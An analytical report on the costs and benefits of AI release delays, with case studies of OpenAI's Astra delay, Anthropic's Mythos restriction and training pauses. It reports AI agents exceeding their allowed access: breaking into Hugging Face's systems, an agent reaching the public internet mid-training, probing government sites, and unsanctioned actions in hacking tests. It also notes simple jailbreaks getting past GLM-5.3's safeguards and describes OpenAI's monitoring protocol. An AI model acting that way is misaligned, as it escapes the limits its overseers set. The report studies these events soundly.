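A pass on a retest can also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study of capability testing, the detection rate dropped sharply beyond a certain level of ability, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to design new tests. In the study's two scenarios, which had different detection rates, the chance of missing the danger threshold altogether after the drop was about 10% and 40%. If the retest in the running example caught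 only half of dangerous models, a pass would leave q at 0.24 instead of 0.06, and the retest would be worth only 0.5.

A clean test result may provide almost no evidence about rare failures. Kaur considers using 520 prompts to distinguish a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts from one that misbehaves once in 2,000. If none of the answers are harmful, a developer that initially saw a 33% chance of having the worse model should lower its estimate only to 28%. A regulator that thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and that releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, would need at least 915 clean prompts if a dangerous model fails once in 100. It would need more than 92,000 if a dangerous model fails once in 10,000. Running many prompts is therefore a poor way to rule out a rare, catastrophic failure. A smaller number of expert attempts to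 elicit harmful behavior can work better if they usually succeed with dangerous models and rarely with harmless ones.

### What if the harm is very large or irreversible?

The case for shipping at r = 0.7 depends on H being 100. If H is just over 150, delay is again the better choice after the single alarm. If H is 10,000, the threshold for delaying falls to half a percent, so almost any alarm would justify waiting.

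But someone who worries about a catastrophe can make K larger in the same way. If losing influence to a careless rival makes a catastrophe more likely, the same enormous harm belongs on both sides of the formula. B then hardly matters, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the lost influence raises it. With q at one third and r at 0.7, delaying lowers the chance by ten percentage points. Shipping would be preferable only if this one six-week delay, through its effect on users and influence, raised the chance of an equally bad outcome by about as much, which is hard to believe. If q were only 2%, however, the delay would lower the chance by 0.6 points, and the argument from influence would be much more plausible.

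Another reason for caution is that some releases can't be undone. Economists who study investment hold that a firm should require more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible commitment, because waiting lets it learn more first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains this in a model of companies adopting AI. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts but can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it should be more willing to delay an open-weight release. It also may not be able to win back users who leave during a delay, which is some reason not to wait. The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime, so it is much stronger when a test is under way.

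A developer might prefer to save its delay for a later and more dangerous model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early to do safety research with pausing later. If the research is equally productive at both times and its lessons carry over fully to later models, the earlier pause is better because it provides protection for longer. The later pause can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early lessons would have gone out of date. Even then, the gain has to outweigh the protection lost before the later pause and any extra danger during it. A developer can reasonably argue that safeguards go out of date quickly, but it has to make that argument to justify postponing the pause.

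### What if the delay removes only part of the harm?

The basic formula assumes the safeguards work perfectly once ready. If they stop only a share e of the harm, the expected harm prevented by a delay is q × H × (1 − r) × e. In the example with r = 0.5, delay was only narrowly better, and it stays better only if the safeguards stop more than 90% of the harm. Waiting for weak filters may therefore bring much less benefit at the same cost.

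A restricted release may be better than either a full release or a full delay. It also removes only part of the harm, but its competitive cost may be much lower. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests scaling the expected harm by how exposed a model is. Release through a public API counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and downloadable weights possibly as more. Suppose that at r = 0.7 a restricted release removes 80% of the preventable harm and has a competitive cost of 5 instead of 15. Its expected loss is 7, compared with 10 for shipping to everyone and 15 for a full delay.

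*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between defenders patching software flaws and attackers learning to exploit them, to find the best length for such a restriction. Releasing a stronger AI model to both sides at once barely helps the defenders, because they have more steps to complete, but giving it to them first does help. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the modeled frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The best head start shrinks as the cost of delay rises.

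A developer could not simply adopt the 24-week figure, because the team chose the cost of delay instead of measuring it and estimated the models' abilities with a panel of AI-simulated experts. More importantly for a race, the team assumed that attackers stay a generation behind until the head start ends, which rules out a rival supplying them with a newer model sooner. Commey's calculation includes that possibility. If defenders take two years on average to deploy their protections and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of protecting anything before the attackers catch up.

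### Who supplies the numbers?

Developers can't yet estimate most of these quantities well. Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from hacking by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They start from $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and call their other inputs illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence too thin to set any numerical limit for biological weapons, the area where several developers have made precautionary designations.

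Commey lists six things that a decision like this depends on and that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute and how much harm casual attackers would do with easy access. Commey also used 2,048 combinations of inputs to test how much the ranking of four release policies depends on the assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide, so an analyst's choice of ranges can strongly affect the result.

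That matters because the developer usually supplies the estimates and can benefit from skewing them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that limits based on estimated risk can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company that wants to ship can similarly bias the decision by overstating r and K. In the example with r = 0.5, raising K from 5 to 7 is enough to turn a delay into a release, and hardly anyone outside the company could show that 7 was wrong. The bias can also favor delay. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income, so a company may restrict a model for longer than is good for the public and justify it as caution.

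Honest people can also use a different threshold from the one they would calculate. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, the calculated threshold for starting tuberculosis treatment was about a 2% to 3% chance of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. A developer's staff might similarly mind harm from their own model more than the same harm from a rival's. The formula weights the two equally, so someone who gives more weight to harm from their own model will want to delay more often than the formula implies.

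Kaur proposes that developers state the loss ratio and prior odds behind each safety claim, and that they fix their decision criteria before they know the results. They could also state r and K in advance. A developer that recorded a replacement share of 0.5 before the test would then have to explain raising it to 0.7 after the alarm.

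## Do users and influence move when a developer waits?

A customer who doesn't want to wait for a delayed model can try a rival's product, use it alongside the old one, or leave for good. Only those who leave for good are a lasting loss. Companies' announced user totals don't measure how many customers leave, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude is counted in both. Studies of what customers do when a rival releases a strong new model are better evidence, because a developer that delays also keeps selling its current model while rivals release newer ones.

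### What customers do when a rival ships

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two marketplaces. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so switching between them takes little effort. Microsoft Azure sells models to firms, which are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's customers. Neither marketplace covers people who use a chatbot at home. One of the researchers works part-time for Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and two work for Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models.

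The team tracked daily use of leading models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several big launches in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. In August, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app and won a huge share of the market within a week. Use of the other leading models still stayed on trend, so the team concludes that Grok Code Fast 1 mostly added to total use.

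This suggests that few existing customers leave in the first three weeks after a rival's launch. But other events may have coincided with the launches, and market shares changed a lot over longer periods. Anthropic had half of OpenRouter's traffic at its peak in early 2025. By the middle of the year Google had just over 40%, and xAI later took share from both. Total use was growing quickly, so a developer could keep all its customers and still lose share if new users went elsewhere. Much of what a developer loses by waiting may therefore be customers it would otherwise have gained.

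The same turnover gives a late model a good chance of finding users. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had no traffic in February, because they had not come out yet, and about 30% of the traffic in September.

Business spending shows a similar pattern. Ramp's *AI adoption surges past 50%, and it’s changing the software market* (2026) draws on transactions by more than 50,000 businesses. Ramp sells company cards and expense software, so its data describe firms that use such products. In a single quarter, Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, while OpenAI's fell from 36.8% to 35.2%. OpenAI's net loss of 1.6 points was about a ninth of Anthropic's 13.9-point gain. Most of that gain must have come from firms that were new to paid AI, left other suppliers or added Anthropic to their existing suppliers.

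### Using several products at once

Many people already have a second chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and the average was 2.83. The independent researchers recruited people mainly through professional networks and technology forums on Reddit, and about four in five respondents used chatbots daily, so the general public probably uses fewer.

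Software developers on OpenRouter also tend to use models from more than one company. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that, in account records from January 2024 to April 2026, seven in ten accounts had used models from at least two providers, and the average account had used more than five models. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and people who want just one company's model have little reason to use it.

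By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms on Azure used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of those that used several still gave one model over 90% of their work, which the team takes as a sign that these firms were experimenting. Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI's models at the time, so some of these firms were probably comparing two models from the same company.

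A person who uses two chatbots can move a task from one to the other in seconds, and can move it back just as easily. A firm that has built its software around one model takes longer to leave, but once it leaves, it is less likely to return when the delayed model ships a few weeks later. A developer that delays briefly will probably lose more casual use than business contracts, although the contracts it does lose may be gone for years.

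Setting up a new AI model takes work, which makes customers reluctant to switch. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for hobbies because teaching another model the same personal details would take too much effort. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how firms configure AI coding tools, grant them permissions and build them into their automated software checks. A lower price can outweigh this effort. The same paper mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the much cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek. The effort of switching helps a developer keep its customers at the start of a delay, but it also makes those who leave harder to win back once they have settled in with a rival.

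Users may also keep preferring the first chatbot they use. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain the gap, or people who have already switched once may be harder to please. If the cause is habit, newcomers who start with a rival during a delay will be hard to win over later.

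### Who stays and who returns

*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z of 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), groups users by the month in which they first used a model. It finds that users tend to stay with a model if they adopt it when it first solves a problem they have, while later users gradually stop using it. According to HackerNoon, about 40% of the users who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later, as were a similar share of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* suggests that later users are often just experimenting or already have what they need.

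If this is right, a delay hurts a developer most when it lets a rival become the first to offer something customers badly want, because the rival then gets the users who are most likely to stay. A developer that is still first when it ships should attract those users itself, a few weeks late.

Some users who stop using a model come back to it. Among people who first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, activity fell and then rose again around the third month. Activity followed the same pattern among people who first used another DeepSeek model in July, with the rise coming around the second month. Both groups returned to a model that was already available, so their behavior doesn't show how many users would return after a safety delay.

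These figures probably overstate what developers lose, because they track individual models. A user who switches from one Claude model to the next counts as a loss for the first, although Anthropic keeps the customer. Both organisations behind the study also have a commercial interest in the subject. OpenRouter charges a fee on the traffic it handles, so it benefits when customers want access to many models, and a16z invests in young companies that hope to win loyal users by being first.

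### How long do rivals take to catch up?

A developer loses fewer users if its delay ends before rivals catch up, because until then customers who want the new ability can't get it anywhere else. Suppose rivals need 12 weeks to match a delayed model, and that an extra 0.05% of the developer's users leave each week before then, out of impatience, and an extra 0.5% each week afterwards. A six-week delay would lose 0.3% of users. A 20-week delay, a little over three times as long, would lose 4.6%, or about 15 times as many.

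The leading developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, are close in capability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for late October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, Astra during that month and Argon in October, so three companies released models with the same score in under eight weeks. A customer may still prefer one of them for a particular job, because a combined score doesn't show how models differ on individual tasks.

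Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

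The gap in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares open and closed models on an index of hacking tests. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models. It also found that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

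Open models aren't always weakest in cybersecurity, though. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. That put it about two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap as much as the choice of subject. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 tests and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may make rivals look closer than they are. A developer that relies on public scores could conclude too early that a delay no longer prevents anything.

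All these estimates count from when a closed model becomes public, but a delay starts earlier, when the developer has a model it could ship. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview arrived about five months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic already had models of that class in February, so rivals took about two months longer than that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3.

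Holding a model back may slow rivals down too. American developers accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the accusation is even partly true, a delay also postpones those rivals' progress, because they can't copy a model until they can use it. But Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from the company's own new designs. The Chinese columnist 佘 (She Zongming, 2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the company still improved on K3 after American developers strengthened their defences against distillation.

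### Customers and attackers have different substitutes

Customers can replace a delayed model once any good rival offers a comparable product, but attackers need a comparable model with weak safeguards. OpenAI and Google put safeguards on their models, so a release by either can replace much of a delayed Anthropic model's value to customers but less of its value to attackers. An open-weight model can replace both. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, but the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

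A delay can therefore lose a developer users and still prevent harm. Suppose a developer holds back a model with new hacking abilities for ten weeks. If a closed rival matches it after eight weeks and an open-weight model after six months, the developer loses some customers in the last two weeks, but attackers who depend on open weights gain nothing during the delay. The closed rival's launch doesn't make the delay useless unless that rival's safeguards are poor.

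Rivals also need enough computers to serve the customers they attract. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. For a closed model, such a shortage would limit how many users a rival can win during a short delay. But Moonshot planned to publish the weights a week later, and other companies could then run the model for anyone it had turned away.

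### How large is the lasting loss?

Suppose a developer with 100 million users delays a model by a month. If an extra 1% of its users leave during that month, it loses an extra 1 million users. If half of them return, the lasting loss is 500,000 users, or 0.5%. The table shows how the lasting loss changes with the percentage who leave and the percentage who return, both of which are invented.

| Extra users who leave | 90% return | 50% return | None return |
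|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 5,000,000 |

The share of users who leave matters most because it limits the loss. If 1% leave, the loss can't exceed 1% even if nobody returns. Lowering the return rate to zero doubles the loss in the middle of the table, while raising the departure rate to 5% multiplies it by five.

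Ramp's data suggest roughly how large a loss is plausible. OpenAI's share fell from 36.8% to 35.2% in a quarter, a relative decline of about 4%, or roughly 1.5% a month, while a competitor's share nearly doubled. New customers may have offset some departures in that net figure, and chatbot users can leave more easily than firms can. Still, losing 5% of users because of a one-month delay would be a faster decline than the one in OpenAI's share that quarter.

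The table leaves out people who would have joined. Suppose 5 million new users would normally arrive during the month, but one in ten chooses a rival instead and half of those stay with it. This adds 250,000 users to the lasting loss. For a developer growing very fast, the missing newcomers could outnumber the users who leave.

If one in five of the 500,000 users lost for good chooses a less careful developer, only those 100,000 add to *K*, the harm from users moving to riskier rivals. But losses add up over repeated delays. A developer that lost 0.5% of its users to each of four delays in a year would end the year with about 2% fewer users than if it hadn't delayed.

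### Does a smaller share mean less influence?

Suppose influence over research, industry norms and laws is proportional to market share. Anthropic had 30.6% of the paying customers in Ramp's data, and losing 0.5% of them would lower its share to about 30.4%. Its share had just risen by 13.9 points in one quarter, about 90 times the size of that loss. The effect of a month's delay on market share, and therefore on influence, would be hard to notice among changes of that size.

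The history of safety frameworks suggests that influence doesn't closely follow market share. When Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model on the index that Demirer and colleagues use, and OpenAI kept the lead until about April 2024. Anthropic set the pattern for the industry while it was behind, and OpenAI was one of the companies that followed with its own framework. This is evidence against the claim that a company can't advance safety from second place.

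Williams and Freund write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Competitors can easily adapt a published framework, regardless of its author's sales. Some companies may have had other reasons to act, such as government pressure, so Anthropic can't take credit for every framework that followed. Lawmakers later drew on these frameworks, and a practice shared by a dozen companies was probably easier to turn into rules than one company's policy would have been, however large the company.

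Someone who believes market share matters can reply that Anthropic was at least a serious competitor. METR, which sells no models, had the idea earlier, but it took a developer to show that a company could adopt a framework and stay in business. This is a good reason to keep at least one careful company close to the frontier. It doesn't count for much against a six-week delay, which would hardly turn a leading developer into a minor one, although years of repeated or very long delays might.

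Market share may matter more for other kinds of influence. Revenue from customers funds safety research, so a developer with less revenue can afford less of it. Karnofsky argues that a developer proposing a joint slowdown may also be more persuasive if it is ahead. But Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. A developer that misses a chance to lead because of a short delay can expect another, provided it can still build a leading model.

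Smaller companies can also influence Anthropic through its current policy. Williams and Freund report that the policy commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. This condition doesn't depend on how many customers the competitor has, so a small developer that used a delay to build better filters and published the results could, in principle, raise the standards of a much larger one.

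Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced with it. If that happens, Anthropic will have lowered the industry's standards through a change it made to protect its influence.

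## What have recent delays and restrictions cost?

Developers rarely publish what a delay cost them, so most of the evidence comes from four recent cases, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. An incident prompted one of the delays, and findings about a model's capabilities prompted the other three.

| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | Was the alarm right? | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
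| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Nothing, but it added stricter filters and security | No visible delay | Still unknown | Blocked requests, extra computing |
| Mythos-class models (Anthropic, 2026) | General access | February to June | Yes | Part of a technical lead |
| Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Some training, then the release | 27 days from alarm to launch | Yes, on OpenAI's own finding | Slower research, monitoring, friction for users |
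| September pause (OpenAI, 2026) | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools | 20 September to 1 October | The incident was real | An abandoned training run |

### Astra, from alarm to launch

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Staff had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

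It is harder to say how much of the training pause the test result caused. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, and disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. On 1 September, it wrote that this pause had followed the break-in. If so, OpenAI would have lost some or all of those two weeks even if Astra had passed every test.

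OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold may not have delayed the version it was about to release. Any delay would show up in the launch date of a later model, but outsiders don't know when OpenAI had planned to launch it.

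OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was judging its own model, but working attacks on real software are much harder to dismiss than a high score on a set of puzzles.

Astra launched two days later, on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

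The launch came 27 days after the alarm, but the delay was probably shorter. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the alarm. If it had privately planned to launch on 20 August, for instance, the delay was two weeks.

### What the Astra delay cost OpenAI

None of OpenAI's three posts on Astra gives a figure for lost customers, revenue or technical lead. The only number OpenAI gives is the roughly 20% of extra computing that monitoring requires. This applies only to the monitored work, so if that work took up 30% of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

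Most of that burden may not come from the Astra finding. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the Astra finding, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools. If later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI could have dropped the extension, but it would still be doing the rest of the monitoring.

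The monitoring can also raise false alarms. When it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single training run. Each of these false alarms might delay work by hours instead of weeks, but there could be many more of them.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports an estimate from outside experts that OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This was not a cost of the delay, because the company would have had to investigate whether or not it delayed anything.

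There is also some evidence that research continued. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, during the slowdown and with the largest run on hold, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The count treats small and large experiments the same, so researchers may have been running many small tests because they couldn't run large ones. AI agents were also taking over more of the work, which could have raised the count by more than the slowdown lowered it. Still, the record suggests that research did not stop.

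The safeguards on Astra also affected customers. OpenAI expected them to disrupt more work at launch than it ultimately intends, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. When a safeguard interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops, which is worse for businesses that have built Astra into their software. These interruptions continue after the launch, so they may matter more to some customers than the four-week wait.

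Delaying may also have spared OpenAI some losses. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Semafor argued that OpenAI had to stop and fix the problem for its own sake, because a company with unreliable products won't last long. If either is right, the delay was partly ordinary business prudence, and a developer that released its model immediately would have suffered other losses.

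### What rivals did in those four weeks

No rival matched the delay. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Axios noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. At the same time, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was arguing that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

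Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week that Astra came out. Customers also had a close substitute throughout. OpenAI priced Astra the same as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) calls it "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had already fallen behind its rivals and open-weight developers in release pace. If the competitive argument is right, OpenAI should have lost users under these conditions.

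Demand for Astra exceeded what OpenAI could serve. By 11 September, eight days after the launch, OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Cheaper plans and the API stayed open.

The halt suggests that OpenAI lost little revenue from its most expensive plan, because in September it lacked the computers to serve more Pro subscribers anyway. An earlier launch would probably have caused the shortage sooner. Some customers could still have left in August and been replaced by new ones.

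Customers who did leave ChatGPT had no obviously less careful rival to move to. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic, the maker of Fable, a slightly higher safety grade than OpenAI. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the count doesn't account for how many tests each model took. Either way, a customer who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in August 2026 would have added little to *K*, the harm from users moving to riskier rivals.

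### What the delay bought

The alarm was correct, so releasing Astra immediately would have put a Critical model on sale with weaker protections. OpenAI tests its models with requests for forbidden hacking help, disguised to get past refusals. Astra refuses 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share left for other filters to catch has fallen from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold drop.

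OpenAI can't credit all of that to the delay. It attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, months before the alarm. It does not say which safeguards were ready on 7 August and which it built afterwards, so readers can't tell what the extra weeks added. The delay most clearly gave OpenAI time to test and strengthen the protections around the model.

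The episode is also relevant to precautionary designations. On 7 August OpenAI had the kind of uncertain result that critics want developers to stop acting on, and within four weeks it proved correct. This shows that a developer can sometimes settle the question quickly, while it is building the safeguards anyway, though one case can't show how often such results are correct.

Some people thought the delay achieved too little for a different reason. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that humans will need more than a "unilateral temporary pause" if they want to stay in charge of their civilisation.

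### The September pause

Less than three weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI paused work again, this time because of an incident in training rather than a capability score. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to access. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any internal use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

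The failure had already happened, so it could not be a false alarm in the way a high score on a capability test can, where the developer has to guess what the model would do in the world. It was less clear how much of the company's work one gap should stop. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the Hugging Face break-in and that its monitoring had raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the company still stopped all comparable work.

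ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so customers kept the services they already had. The clearest loss was the affected training run, which OpenAI said it would abandon and replace with one that uses more alignment training. The computing that went into the old run was largely wasted. The other work lost up to 11 days, and outsiders again can't see the effect on future launch dates.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a week before the incident that putting more weight on safety would have a cost, but one worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Halting training for eleven days could plausibly have hurt OpenAI's competitive position, since the companies are so closely matched. But OpenAI would need evidence that a rival gained, such as customers lost during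 the pause, contracts that went elsewhere, or a launch that slipped behind a competitor's.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also slowed down. After its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training and the setup of some training environments, 北京商报 reports. It had insisted in August that it didn't need a pause. The two companies made no agreement, but both were diverting staff and time to similar problems, so OpenAI's relative loss was smaller than the length of its pauses suggests.

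*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. A company that expected each pause to do lasting damage would probably not say it expects more, unless it thought the alternative was worse. By the end of November, OpenAI was also proposing shared safety standards for the industry, which would spread the burden across companies.

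### Anthropic's restricted Mythos models

Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026, much longer than OpenAI held back Astra, and let only its cyber defence partners use them. In April it announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When Anthropic released a safer version to everyone in June, one of its product heads told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

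The alarm was almost certainly justified, since the flaws were real and in widely used software. The restriction lasted only about two months from the announcement.

Fasano and colleagues estimate that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 caught up about five months after the announcement, roughly three months after Anthropic's general release. For attackers who depend on open weights, the replacement share was therefore close to zero throughout the restriction. A developer that assumed in February that rivals would soon make the restriction pointless would have been wrong.

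Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start for this step in ability was 24 weeks, though a developer could reasonably dispute their assumptions. The partners had only about two months before Anthropic's general release, but that version had filters. Attackers who needed an unfiltered model had to wait for GLM-5.3, which gave defenders about 22 weeks from the announcement.

The cost is even harder to see than Astra's. The main evidence is Amodei's remark that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its lead, which he made while answering the charge that the company puts competition first. A lead is also hard to measure when rivals keep their best models private. If he is right, the restriction weakened Anthropic's technical position, but it did not deter investors when the company sold shares in November. They might have paid even more without the restriction, but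 a company that could still attract them had not lost its place at the frontier.

Defenders outside the chosen group were also worse off, because they had to wait until June for a tool that large partners could already use on their own code. Some of the partners' repairs would have protected these defenders too, because many organisations run the same operating systems and browsers. But those repairs would not have protected software that a hospital had commissioned for itself. In the decision model, this loss is part of *B*, the benefits people go without, and it can be large even if no customer moves to a rival.

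### Claude Opus 4 and the price of filters

Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 designation of Claude Opus 4 caused little or no visible delay. The company released the model on 22 May 2025 and activated the safeguards the same day. It had prepared them in advance and may have held the model until they were ready, but it announced no postponement. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, did not get the stricter safeguards.

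The cost came from the filters, which use separate AI models to check what goes into and comes out of the main model. When Anthropic's researchers tested filters of this kind in early 2025, the computing needed to run the model rose by about 24%. The model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about 3,800 in every million. Those figures are for an earlier version of the filters, not the one on Opus 4, which concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

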